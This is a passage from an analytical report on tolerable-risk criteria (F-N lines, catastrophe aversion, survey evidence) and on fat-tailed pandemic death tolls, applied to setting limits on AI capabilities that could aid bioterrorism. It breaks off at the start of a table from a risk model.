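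Accident records also couldn't be used to check whether sites were complying. If 1,000 sites were all exactly at the Dutch limit for 1,000 deaths, the country would have one such accident every million years on average.

In practice, Britain and the Netherlands differed much less than their F-N lines. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared the two countries and found the resulting land use and levels of risk "very similar", which he called surprising. He warned that identical numbers can mean different things in different legal systems. The operator of a British site just below the limit must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable (the ALARP duty), while Dutch authorities could approve a site above their line if they gave good reasons. DEGAS described Dutch policy on group risk as several orders of magnitude more risk-averse than English policy. The lines do differ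 that much, but Ale's comparison suggests that the resulting risks did not.

### How far limits differ

In a survey by Ehrhart and colleagues, cited by Koessler and colleagues, the limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths range from 10^-11 to 10^-6 per year, a factor of 100,000. The Dutch line, at 10^-9, is within this range. The British line, at 10^-5, is ten times looser than the loosest limit in the survey.

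The choice of slope explains part of this spread. Two regulators who agree on a limit of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths will differ by a factor of 100 at 1,000 deaths if one uses k = 1 and the other k = 2. Their lines may also be set at different levels. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* identifies the slope and the absolute level as the main issues in setting these lines. The agency's upper limit for accidents with at least one death is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times stricter than the Dutch line at that point and a hundred times stricter than the British one.

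Small differences in judgement can have large effects on the height of the line. In the flood engineers' formula, C depends on the square of the policy factor, so raising the factor from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the line a hundred times looser. Both values are for people exposed against their will, with 0.01 used if they get no benefit and 0.1 if they get some. Reasonable people could disagree about which value fits a chemical plant that employs half a town, or an AI model that millions of people use.

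These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, which suggests that they reflect what governments decided about particular industries, and what those industries could manage, rather than how much worse the public considers a large disaster. The British point came from a decision about Canvey Island and the Dutch line from a policy on LPG. The Danish agency defends its limits on individual risk partly by arguing that plants with good safety measures can realistically meet them. Such limits may work well for their own industries, but they are weak evidence of how much risk people would tolerate from a different technology.

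A government that wanted an F-N line for AI would therefore have to choose its slope and height, and decide whether it applied to one model or to all models together. People may disagree even more about what risk is tolerable than about how large the risk is, since the upper and lower quartiles of Parry and colleagues' outbreak forecasts differed by only a factor of 200.

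## Is a death in a disaster worse than a death alone?

Suppose Ann and Ben must face one of two coin tosses. In a joint toss, heads kills both and tails kills neither. In a split toss, heads kills Ann and tails kills Ben. Either way, each has a 1 in 2 chance of dying, and expected deaths are one. Anyone who prefers one toss to the other must therefore care about something besides expected deaths and individual risk.

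Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, adapt this example from the economist Peter Diamond. They call a preference for the split toss catastrophe aversion, because it avoids the outcome in which both die. They call a preference for the joint toss catastrophe acceptance, and indifference catastrophe neutrality. The terms also apply to larger groups. If two risks have the same expected deaths, the more catastrophic one has outcomes spread further towards no deaths at one end and many at the other. A limit on expected deaths reflects catastrophe neutrality, while the Dutch line, with its slope of 2, reflects strong aversion.

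People facing a risk of death sometimes have reason to split up and sometimes have reason to stay together. The American president and vice-president do not fly together, so that one crash cannot kill both. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and who know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which. He thought they should all take the same plane, because each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves, but if they fly together, nobody is left to mourn the others. Both cases depend on how the deaths affect the survivors, so neither shows that two deaths at once are better or worse in themselves.

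### Counting the consequences

The harm from a disaster can grow faster than the number of people it strikes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region's hospitals can treat 10,000 patients in an epidemic, and that 2% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients die. If 10,000 people fall ill, 200 die. If 100,000 fall ill at once, 200 treated and 9,000 untreated patients die, which is 46 times as many deaths from ten times as many patients.

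Institutions can fail too. A company that causes a very large accident may not have enough money to compensate the victims, and Rheinberger and Treich doubt that courts would still operate after a large asteroid impact. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the deaths of 200 million people, about two thirds of all Americans, would harm society much more than a million times as much as the deaths of 200.

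Expected deaths already include the untreated patients. A collapsed government or a loss of public trust is harder to measure, but an analyst can list it as a separate harm and estimate its size. The judge Richard Posner did something similar for human extinction. He multiplied a future population of 12 billion by $28 million per life, which gives $336 quadrillion. The US Environmental Protection Agency used about $8 million per life at the time of Rheinberger and Treich's review. Posner chose a higher figure to reflect the horror of extinction, so readers can see how much weight he added and disagree with it.

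Catastrophe aversion in the strict sense means giving deaths more weight because they happen together, even after the analyst has included every further consequence.

A slope of 2 encodes this strict kind of aversion, whatever its supporters intended, because an F-N line depends only on the number of deaths. If a site can have only one kind of accident, the rule F ≤ C/N^2 is the same as F × N^2 ≤ C, so the regulator is treating an accident with N deaths as N^2 times as bad as an accident with one. Each death in a thousand-death accident then counts a thousand times as much as a death alone.

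Supporters could reply that N^2 is a rough allowance for disruption and lost trust. That works only if those harms are as bad as 90 further deaths when an accident kills ten people, and 999,000 when it kills a thousand. The hospital example does not follow any such rule. Going from 10,000 patients to 100,000 multiplies deaths by 46, but going from 100,000 to a million multiplies them by less than 11, because the hospitals are already full. An analyst who counted the untreated patients and then also applied a slope of 2 would count the overload twice.

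The Dutch flood engineers' derivation avoids these questions by limiting how much the national death toll varies from year to year. But it doesn't explain why a government should dislike variation so much if it has already counted the harm that bad years do to the country.

### Equal concern for each victim

The main moral argument against giving extra weight to deaths in disasters is that a person loses as much by dying alone as by dying with others. A rule that scores accidents by N^2, where N is the number of deaths, makes the value of saving one person depend on how many others die. Saving one person from an accident that would otherwise kill only that person lowers the score by 1. If the accident would otherwise kill 100 people, saving one of them lowers the score by 100^2 − 99^2 = 199. Under this rule, a rescue helicopter with one free seat should always fly to the larger accident,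 although it saves one life either way.

Giving extra weight to deaths in disasters can also override what everyone at risk would choose, as in the earlier example of a country that could afford only one of two safeguards. Economists say this violates the Pareto principle, under which a planner should not reject an option everyone prefers.

Those who give extra weight to deaths in disasters can accept that a government will save fewer lives if the disaster it prevents would also destroy something the survivors need. They then have to say what that thing is and roughly how much it is worth, which again means counting consequences separately from deaths.

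### Fairness and Keeney's result

A concern for fairness can even favour the more catastrophic risk. The American decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), which showed that a wish to spread risk evenly conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, restate the proof and its assumptions:

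- The planner judges a situation by the expected utility of the number of deaths. Utility here is a score, u(N), for each possible death toll N.
- People's risks are independent, both before and after any change, so one person's death makes another's neither more nor less likely.
- The planner makes risks fairer by moving some probability of death from a more exposed person to a less exposed one. Expected deaths stay the same, and the two people do not swap places.

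Suppose that Ann is certain to die and Ben is safe. There will be exactly one death. The planner could make this fairer by giving each of them a 1 in 2 chance of death, decided by separate coins. Expected deaths are still one, but now there is a 1 in 4 chance that nobody dies, a 1 in 2 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 4 chance that both do. If the planner prefers this arrangement, then

¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1), so u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1)

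This means that the second death lowers utility by less than the first. Catastrophe aversion requires the second death to lower utility by more, so no function of the number of deaths can satisfy both conditions.

The result doesn't depend on starting with a certain death. If Ann's risk is p, Ben's is a smaller q, and the planner moves an amount d from Ann to Ben, the probability that both die becomes

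(p − d)(q + d) = pq + d(p − q − d)

The last term is positive as long as d is less than the gap between the two risks, so the chance of two deaths rises, and the chance of no deaths rises by the same amount. For example, if Ann's risk is 50% and Ben's is 25%, moving both to 37.5% raises the chance that both die from 12.5% to about 14.1%. Adding other people doesn't change this result, provided that their risks are independent too.

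The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If the planner replaces Ann's certain death with the split toss, the risks become equal but exactly one person still dies, because Ben survives if and only if Ann dies. Bernard and colleagues show that, for two people, a fairer distribution is more catastrophic only if it raises the chance that both die, which depends on how strongly the two risks are linked afterwards.

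Disasters usually link people's risks so that many die together. Bernard and colleagues imagine a car navigation system that evens out drivers' crash risk by making up for differences in skill. If a software fault could make the system fail in every car on the same day, the system would also make many simultaneous deaths more likely. Fairness and catastrophe avoidance conflict more sharply here than in Keeney's proof.

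A government can still care about both fairness and avoiding large accidents. Keeney's result applies to a planner who judges outcomes by a single function of the death toll, whereas Dutch policy had one limit for each person's risk and another for large accidents. The result also gives no reason to put fairness first.

Another idea of fairness concerns the outcome of the toss. In the joint toss, Ann and Ben always meet the same fate, while in the split toss one always loses everything and the other loses nothing. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes may therefore prefer the joint toss. Bovens and Fleurbaey, in *Evaluating life or death prospects* (2012), found that there are more ways to respect fairness both before and after the event when the only outcomes are life and death than in the general case.

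Rheinberger and Treich note that outcomes are most equal when either everybody dies or nobody does. Anyone who consistently favoured equal outcomes would therefore prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction to the certain death of one person in a thousand. Few people would accept that, so equality of outcomes is a poor guide for the largest catastrophes.

### What people choose in surveys

Regulators often assume that the public is catastrophe averse. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed more willing to accept many small accidents than rarer, more severe ones, even if the small accidents did much more harm in total. Most surveys that test this directly have found the opposite. Of the 19 entries in Rheinberger and Treich's table of studies about human lives, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

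Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In 1995 Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When allocating a safety budget, 23% preferred to spend it on preventing large accidents.

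Officials may see this differently from the public. Carlsson and colleagues found in 2012 that members of the Swedish public would rather prevent frequent single deaths on the roads than large accidents. Among public administrators, about 40% favoured preventing large accidents, about 40% favoured preventing small ones, and the rest had no preference. A French study of 22 senior administrators found strong catastrophe aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have answered with their duties in mind.

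Some of the evidence for acceptance is about fairness. In an experiment by Keller and Sarin, 100 islanders faced a fatal disease and there was too little serum to protect them fully. The public health officer could give everyone a small dose, which left each person with a 10% risk of death, or give all the serum to the 50 northerners, which left them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Expected deaths were ten in both cases. All but one of the 53 subjects chose to share the serum equally.

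Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses spread the possible death tolls further apart. But the variance of the number of deaths, a standard measure of spread, is only slightly higher with equal doses (9) than with unequal ones (8.75). The subjects' answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so they were probably not thinking about a larger disaster.

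Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott tested Keeney's conflict directly in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982). They asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each member. One hundred respondents chose the certain death, which rules out two or more deaths. The researchers took this as evidence of catastrophe aversion. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 subjects chose the independent risks.

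Wording can also reverse the answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked subjects to choose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical disease that threatened to kill 600 people. Under one programme, exactly 400 would die. The other offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the programmes were described in terms of deaths, 78% of subjects chose the gamble, but 72% chose the certain result when the same programmes were described in terms of lives saved. Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved, and 43% chose the certain result. A regulator could find support for either preference by choosing the wording.

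People may also give too little weight to large numbers because they can't imagine them. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that subjects cared less about saving a given number of lives when more lives were at risk, an effect the researchers called psychophysical numbing. In another study, subjects said a planner should be held accountable for many small accidents but regarded rare large ones as random. If such reactions explain the 13 results, the surveys show how people respond to numbers more than what they would want on reflection. The surveys are still evidence against the claim that the public wants extra weight for disasters.

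### Dread of a cause and dread of a number

The studies commissioned by HSE suggest that people's dread depends more on how they might die than on how many others die too. In one, Chilton and colleagues ran focus groups in 2003 with 78 people in Newcastle, Norwich, Edinburgh and London. Each person chose between small increases in their own risk of death from two causes, for example an extra 10 in 50 million from either. They chose first knowing only how common each cause was, then again after learning what the causes were, and any change in their answers measured dread. Because the subjects were thinking about their own deaths, the results can't show whether a death is worse when other people die in the same accident.

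Another of the HSE studies asked people to choose as citizens between programmes that would prevent 10, 15, 25 or 50 deaths. The programmes also differed in the victims' ages, how long they would suffer and who was to blame. People gave priority to victims under 40, to those who would suffer for years and to those who were not at fault. They clearly preferred preventing rail deaths to preventing car deaths, but the questions described the car drivers as responsible for their own accidents. After the study's statistical model was used to adjust for blame, a rail death counted only 1.16 times as much as a car death.

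Train crashes can kill far more people than car crashes. But even if accident size explained the whole 16% difference, that would be small compared with the weighting in the Dutch rule, which counts each death in a ten-death accident ten times as much as a death alone.

People show stronger aversion when the hazard is nuclear. In 2006 Itaoka and colleagues asked people what they would pay to reduce the risks of generating electricity, including nuclear accidents that could kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Respondents focused more on the number of deaths than on the probability. By contrast, Rheinberger's 2010 study of road accidents found catastrophe acceptance. People may dread nuclear accidents because they are unfamiliar and out of their control, and AI-enabled pandemics are also both. That is a reason to expect public alarm about such pandemics, but it doesn't show how much worse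 each additional death would be.

### Aversion to small probabilities

Two other studies seem to favour stricter limits on disasters, but for a different reason. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, surveyed colleagues at IRSN, the French institute for nuclear safety. The starting point was a diagram that the engineer F. R. Farmer published in 1967 to help choose sites for nuclear reactors. Momal expresses Farmer's idea as a formula for the seriousness of a risk with probability p and loss x:

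V = p^(1−a) × x

When a is 0, V is the expected loss. Farmer's line implies an a of about 0.33. If a is 0.5, the probability has to fall by a factor of four to halve the risk.

Momal asked 37 respondents how far the probability of a nuclear accident would have to fall to divide the risk by 2, 3, 5 and 10. They answered for a severe accident and for a major one with releases like those at Fukushima. At most 30% gave risk-neutral answers throughout. Among those whose answers showed aversion, the parameter a averaged about 0.4 to 0.45 for the severe accident and more than 0.6 for the major one.

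These values seem to support a steep line. On a plot of probability against loss, risks that the formula rates as equally serious lie on a line with a slope of 1/(1 − a). The slope is 1.5 for Farmer's value, 1.7 to 1.8 for the average answers for the severe accident, and 2.5 or more for the answers for the major accident. The Dutch slope of 2 corresponds to a = 0.5.

But Momal never asked anyone to weigh a larger accident against a smaller one. The formula assumes that a loss counts in proportion to its size, so all the aversion comes from the probability. With Farmer's value, a 1 in a million risk counts for about 100 times its expected loss, whether it threatens one person or a thousand. Making an accident less likely also increases the weight on the expected loss that remains, which Momal admits may seem odd.

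The answers are not very reliable. Respondents had five to ten minutes and found the questions extremely difficult, and most felt they were taking a test. Some squared the number in the question, which gives a = 0.5 exactly, so their answers could match the Dutch slope without reflecting any view about large accidents. Momal concluded that face-to-face interviews would work better than paper questionnaires.

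*The Cost of Risk Aversion* (Prevaes 2023), a master's thesis at TU Delft, used choices about floods to estimate attitudes to the size of a loss and to its probability separately. As losses grew, each further unit of loss mattered less to the respondents, whereas a slope above 1 requires each further unit to matter more. Respondents also treated small probabilities as larger than they were, and barely distinguished between probabilities below 1 in 100.

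When Prevaes applied these preferences to Dutch flood standards, the optimal flood probabilities fell about tenfold, at a cost of €37 a year for each resident. The treatment of small probabilities influenced this result most, which is a doubtful reason for a government to spend the money. People who can't tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk give little guidance on which of the two to tolerate, and most of the limits on the British and Dutch lines are lower still.

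### From road deaths to pandemics

None of this evidence supports a particular exponent above 1. Two studies estimated the exponent directly, by assuming that people regard an accident with N deaths as N^g times as bad as an accident with one death. In both, most subjects made choices that implied a g below 1. Rheinberger's separate choice experiment on road accidents gave an estimate of 0.84, so an accident with ten times as many deaths would seem only about seven times as bad. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected every formula of this kind.

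The findings also give little evidence of how people judge disasters that kill millions. Most of the problems that Rheinberger and Treich review involve fewer than 1,000 people, and the road experiment involved between one and six deaths a year. Fischhoff went up to 100,000 deaths and found catastrophe acceptance. Sunstein's ranking exercise went up to 200 million deaths and found the same, but he attributed this to people's neglect of unlikely disasters and thought that the largest risk should be ranked first.

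Applying either kind of exponent to a pandemic gives results that almost nobody would defend. If an epidemic killed 8 million people, an exponent of 0.84 would make each death count about a thirteenth as much as a death alone. An exponent of 2 would make the epidemic as bad as 64 trillion separate deaths, or 8,000 times the number of people alive. Disruption to the present population could not account for a figure that large. Lost future generations might, as in Kent's calculation, but an analyst who thinks a pandemic would prevent those lives can count them directly.

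## What fat-tailed pandemic losses do to each measure

Most of the examples so far gave each accident or epidemic a fixed death toll, but the death tolls of real epidemics vary far too much for that. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed at least 1,000 people. The median epidemic killed 76,000, but the average is 4.9 million because a few were enormous. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people, 39% of the total for all 72.

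No single road crash kills more than a tiny fraction of a country's yearly total, so last year's total is a good guide to this year's. The average death toll from pandemics, however, depends mainly on events so rare that the historical record may not contain one. Cirillo and Taleb think comparing pandemics with car accidents or falls from ladders is a common and harmful mistake.

### How the worst case sets the average

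The simplest model of a fat tail is a power law:

P(deaths ≥ N) = (m/N)^a, for N ≥ m

Here m is the death toll of the smallest epidemic considered, and the tail exponent a determines how fast the probability falls as N rises. With a = 1, half of the epidemics that kill at least N people kill at least 2N. With a = 0.62, the value implied by Cirillo and Taleb's fit, 65% of them do.

Contagion can produce a fat tail because it compounds. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that an epidemic's death toll can have a fat tail even when its growth rate has a thin one. If the chance of another doubling stays the same no matter how many have already occurred, the death toll follows a power law.

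To find the average, recall that expected deaths are the sum of the probabilities of reaching each death toll. Every epidemic in the model kills at least m people, which contributes m to the average. Above m, an integral can replace the sum. No epidemic can kill more people than exist, so suppose that any epidemic that would otherwise pass some maximum M kills exactly M. For any a except 1, the average is then

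m + ∫ (m/N)^a dN, from m to M = m + m^a (M^(1−a) − m^(1−a))/(1−a)

If a is above 1, M^(1−a) shrinks towards zero as M grows, and the average approaches m × a/(a − 1). If a is below 1, M^(1−a) and the average both keep growing. The table gives average deaths per epidemic when m is 100,000.

| Largest possible epidemic (M) | Average with a = 1.5 | Average with a = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 280,000 | 1.4 million |
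| 100 million | 294,000 | 3.5 million |
| 1 billion | 298,000 | 8.6 million |
| 8 billion | 299,000 | 19 million |

With a = 0.62, an epidemic twice as large is 0.65 times as likely, so each doubling in size adds 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 times as many expected deaths as the doubling before it. About 1 in 300 of the model's epidemics kill a billion people or more, but these account for 72% of the average in the bottom row.

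This is also why the average of a short record usually falls below the true mean. Cirillo and Taleb's list has 35 epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths. Under the model in the bottom row, a record of 35 epidemics has an 89% chance of including none with a billion deaths. Such records average 5.3 million deaths per epidemic, little more than a quarter of the model's mean of 19 million. In the other 11% of records, a single billion-death epidemic raises the average by at least 28 million. The errors cancel out over many records, but historians have only one, and its average is probably too low.

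### The record of epidemics

Researchers have fitted tail exponents below 1 to two large sets of historical data. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, excluding any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. Duration and death toll were known for 182 of them. The researchers calculated each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population.

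A single curve fitted the intensities over almost four orders of magnitude, with a tail exponent of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense was about a fifth as likely. Changing each record at random by up to 50% did not undermine the fit. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, but the mix of small and large ones seemed stable.

An exponent for intensity can't simply replace the exponent *a* in the formula for deaths, because intensity also depends on how long an epidemic lasts. An epidemic that kills 30 million people in three years has a third of the intensity of one that kills 30 million in one year.

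Cirillo and Taleb fitted total deaths, which cannot exceed the world's population. They therefore replaced each death toll with a stretched version that is almost the same for epidemics of historical size but rises to infinity as the toll approaches the whole population. The Black Death's 137.5 million, for example, became 138.7 million. They fitted a power-law tail to the stretched numbers above 200,000 deaths, which gave an exponent a of about 0.62, and then converted back. The resulting average was 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above 200,000, compared with 13.9 million in the record. When they altered each death toll by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data, the exponent stayed below 1.

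In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral replied that the data don't establish a power law. He fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law. Simulated data from that distribution looked just like the historical record on every test Cirillo and Taleb had used. A true power law would also have given a steady exponent wherever the tail was taken to begin, but the fitted exponent rose from 0.34 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000 and more than 1 for the very largest.

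Corral also doubted the record, which lists only the Black Death between the 730s and 1485 and omits at least ten Spanish epidemics that killed more than 10,000 people each. Altering or deleting entries at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct a record that over-represents large events.

Even if this criticism is right, the average is still hard to measure. The log-normal distribution has a finite mean, but in Corral's fit the mean for epidemics that reach a million deaths is 109 million. The 18 such epidemics in the record averaged 21 million, and most simulated records also gave averages close to 21 million. However, Corral found a theoretical reason to expect a fat tail. If governments respond to a large outbreak until each case causes about one more, a simple model of contagion gives a power law with an exponent of 0.5.

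*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) uses the Marani data to estimate yearly losses. It starts from the corrected fit in *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) and estimates that an epidemic at least as intense as Covid-19 happens about once in 105 years. Marani and colleagues had originally estimated once in 59 years.

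Glennerster and colleagues also had to limit how far the tail extends. They capped intensity at 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people per year, based on the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths over three years. With that cap, the expected loss from deaths is $519 billion a year. Halving the cap lowers the loss to $339 billion, and doubling it raises the loss to $640 billion. With no cap short of human extinction, the loss is $1,283 billion.

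Without their adjustments for economic growth and discounting, $519 billion corresponds to about 240,000 expected deaths a year. Other estimates are much higher. Glennerster, Che and colleagues, in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, cite one of 720,000 deaths a year from epidemic influenza alone and another of 2.5 million from respiratory diseases. The 240,000 figure covers every kind of epidemic, yet it is only about a tenth of the highest estimate. This is partly because it uses the rate of epidemics over the last 20 years, which was low by historical standards.

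### Natural and deliberate epidemics

A deliberate outbreak spreads by the same process as a natural one. If fat tails come from compounding growth, they should appear in both. A risk model could then use the size distribution of natural epidemics and let AI change only how often epidemics begin. Marani and colleagues similarly kept the size distribution fixed while the yearly number of epidemics varied.

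That assumption could be wrong in either direction. An attacker can choose a pathogen for its ability to spread or kill, and release it in several places at once. A capable AI model might therefore make epidemics larger as well as more frequent. But an attacker may also make a pathogen that spreads poorly, or copy one for which a vaccine exists. Natural epidemics enter the record only after they have killed many people, so the record doesn't show how often an attack would fail.

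The response to pandemics has also changed. Much of the record comes from periods without antibiotics, vaccines or modern hospitals, and Corral warns that statistics from those periods have limited use today. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which unchecked spread of Covid-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. But air travel can now carry a disease around the world in days.

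*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates 2.5 million deaths from an epidemic started by a lone attacker, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. The power law with a = 0.62 and m = 100,000 is close to this estimate within that range, since it puts only 6% of epidemics above 10 million deaths. But if deaths are capped at 8 billion, those 6% account for 96% of the power law's average. Two analysts could therefore agree about 19 in 20 epidemics and still disagree greatly about expected deaths.

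Natural epidemics are therefore reasonable evidence that deliberate ones could have a fat tail, but weak evidence for any particular exponent.

### Expected deaths

Applying a limit on expected deaths requires both a tail exponent, a, and a cap on deaths per epidemic. If a = 0.62, raising the cap from 10 million deaths to 8 billion multiplies the average deaths per epidemic by 14, so the yearly probability of an epidemic must be 14 times lower to meet the same limit.

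The exponent a can matter even more. Cirillo and Taleb estimated 1/a at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which gives a usual 95% range for a of about 0.38 to 1.66. With m at 100,000 and a cap of 8 billion, the average falls from 177 million deaths at the lower end of this range to 250,000 at the upper end, a factor of about 700.

Analysts who agree on the exponent and on a maximum of 8 billion deaths must still decide how the tail ends. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, calculated the average death toll of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people in several ways, always with an exponent of 0.62. Counting every epidemic that would pass 8 billion deaths as exactly 8 billion, as the formula above does, gives 29.9 million. Removing those epidemics from the distribution gives 18.3 million. If the probability starts to fall much faster at around 80 million deaths,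 the average is 2.7 million.

Corral thinks an early fall is more realistic, because an epidemic spreads through networks of contact and rarely reaches everyone. Cirillo and Taleb's method puts extra probability on epidemics that kill almost the entire population. Data from 72 epidemics can't show which is right, because the power-law versions barely differ below a billion deaths, and a record of that length has only about a 1% chance of including a larger epidemic.

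### Tail probability

If the risk model starts at 100,000 deaths, an analyst applying a limit on the probability of an epidemic at least that large needs only the yearly probability that one begins, and neither the exponent nor the cap matters. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a theoretical case that suits this measure, in which damage jumps once some property of an AI system, such as its computing resources, passes a critical point. Limiting the chance of passing that point then limits the chance of very large damage. Perrier assumes the jump, so the model is not evidence that AI systems behave this way.

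The tail probability's advantage shrinks as the death toll in the limit rises. As the exponent increases from 0.38 to 1.66, the share of epidemics above 100,000 deaths that kill at least a million falls from 42% to 2%, a factor of 19. The share that kill at least a billion falls from 3% to about 1 in 4 million, a factor of more than 100,000. A tail probability at a billion deaths is therefore much harder to estimate than the average, and only a limit at a moderate death toll avoids this difficulty.

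A limit on the probability of exceeding a moderate death toll avoids this problem only by ignoring how far an epidemic exceeds that toll, which matters most when the tail is fat. Suppose an AI model helped attackers make deadlier pathogens without making an outbreak more likely, and this lowered the tail exponent a from 0.62 to 0.5. With a cap of 8 billion deaths, average deaths per epidemic would nearly triple, from 19 million to 56 million, but the probability of at least 100,000 deaths would stay the same.

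### F-N lines

An F-N line applies to every size of epidemic, but with a fat tail, one size usually decides the result. If p is the yearly probability of an epidemic with at least m deaths, the F-N curve is F(N) = p(m/N)^a. The line allows C/N^k. Dividing the limit by the curve shows how much room is left at each death toll:

(C/N^k) / (p(m/N)^a) = (C/(p × m^a)) × N^(a−k)

When k is greater than a, the exponent a − k is negative, and the room shrinks as N grows. The curve is always closest to the line at the largest epidemic considered, M. It stays within the limit only if

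p ≤ (C/m^a) × M^(a−k)

The British slope of 1 and the Dutch slope of 2 are both greater than 0.62. The analyst has to choose M for a pandemic, whereas at a chemical plant the number of people within reach of a fire or toxic cloud determines it. The table shows how many times smaller the permitted p becomes when M rises from 10 million to 8 billion deaths and m stays at 100,000.

| Limit | a = 0.62 | a = 1.5 |
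|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 14 times | 1.07 times |
| Probability of 100,000 or more deaths | No change | No change |
| F-N line with k = 1 | 13 times | No change |
| F-N line with k = 2 | 10,000 times | 28 times |

Because 1 is less than 1.5, the k = 1 line is tightest at the smallest epidemic instead of the largest, so it does not change in the last column.

The first and third rows are close when a = 0.62 because a k = 1 line then limits expected deaths to roughly a fixed multiple of C. If M is far above m and a is below 1, the average is roughly m^a × M^(1−a)/(1−a). Multiplying this by the largest p that the line permits gives expected deaths of about C/(1−a), or 2.6 × C. For such a curve, a risk-neutral F-N line is practically the same as a limit on expected deaths, and both depend equally on the worst case.

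A slope of 2 was attractive for industrial sites partly because it limits expected deaths. But when the tail extends to pandemics, disagreement about the worst case changes the permitted probability by a factor of 10,000. If a regulator adopted the Dutch slope without specifying the largest epidemic to consider, whoever drew the curve would make most of the decision.

Replacing the power law with a log-normal distribution hardly changes this. A log-normal tail behaves like a power law whose exponent rises slowly with the death toll, and an F-N line is tightest where that exponent reaches k. With Corral's fitted values, the exponent reaches 1 only at about 5.6 billion deaths and stays below 2 even if everyone in the world dies.

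### Can anyone know the average?

Cirillo and Taleb disagree with Corral about the shape of the tail, but both sides advise against relying on the average. Cirillo and Taleb want governments to plan for extremes, as the Dutch did when they used the statistics of the highest sea levels to design dikes. Corral concludes that it is "pointless" to calculate averages the data can't determine, because the result depends more on the chosen model than on the evidence. He recommends other measures of risk.

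A limit on tail probability at a moderate death toll follows Corral's advice better than Cirillo and Taleb's. Cirillo and Taleb worry most about the largest pandemics, which they think could threaten humanity's existence, and a limit at 100,000 deaths doesn't distinguish those from much smaller ones.

Defenders of the average reply that an uncertain quantity can still matter more than one that is easy to estimate. If a = 0.62 and the cap is 8 billion, a limit at 100,000 deaths counts an epidemic that kills 19 million on average as only 100,000 deaths, about half of one percent of the expected harm. Because the tail is uncertain, Glennerster and colleagues vary the cap and their other assumptions. Their estimate of total losses, which includes lost output and schooling, never falls below $356 billion a year, which supports their case for spending on vaccine capacity even without an exact figure.

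Glennerster and colleagues' method works better for spending decisions than for a safety limit. A government deciding whether to build vaccine factories can use a low estimate of the losses, because factories worth building on that estimate are also worth building on a higher one. Capping the tail at the 1918 influenza was therefore cautious for their purpose. The same cap would be lenient in a limit on AI, because leaving out the largest pandemics makes a dangerous model look safer. A cautious limit needs a high estimate of expected deaths, and the record of past epidemics sets no firm upper bound on deaths short of everyone dying.

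## The capability limit that each measure gives

To derive a capability limit, an analyst needs to know how much an AI ability raises the yearly probability of an epidemic and how many people an epidemic would kill. Righetti, who gave the earlier estimate of 2.5 million deaths, estimates both for one danger, an individual or very small group who deliberately starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model leaves out states, organised groups and laboratory accidents.

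### From a laboratory test to a yearly risk

Righetti's model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people of a given type
- the share who could synthesise a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also get past practical obstacles, such as the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the probability that an attack becomes an epidemic, which here means at least 10,000 deaths
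- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

It has separate figures for about 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates, 20 million people with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and 200 million others.

In the main scenario, AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, from 1% to 11%. Another trial shows that graduates with AI can write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The scenario assumes no added safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

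| | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
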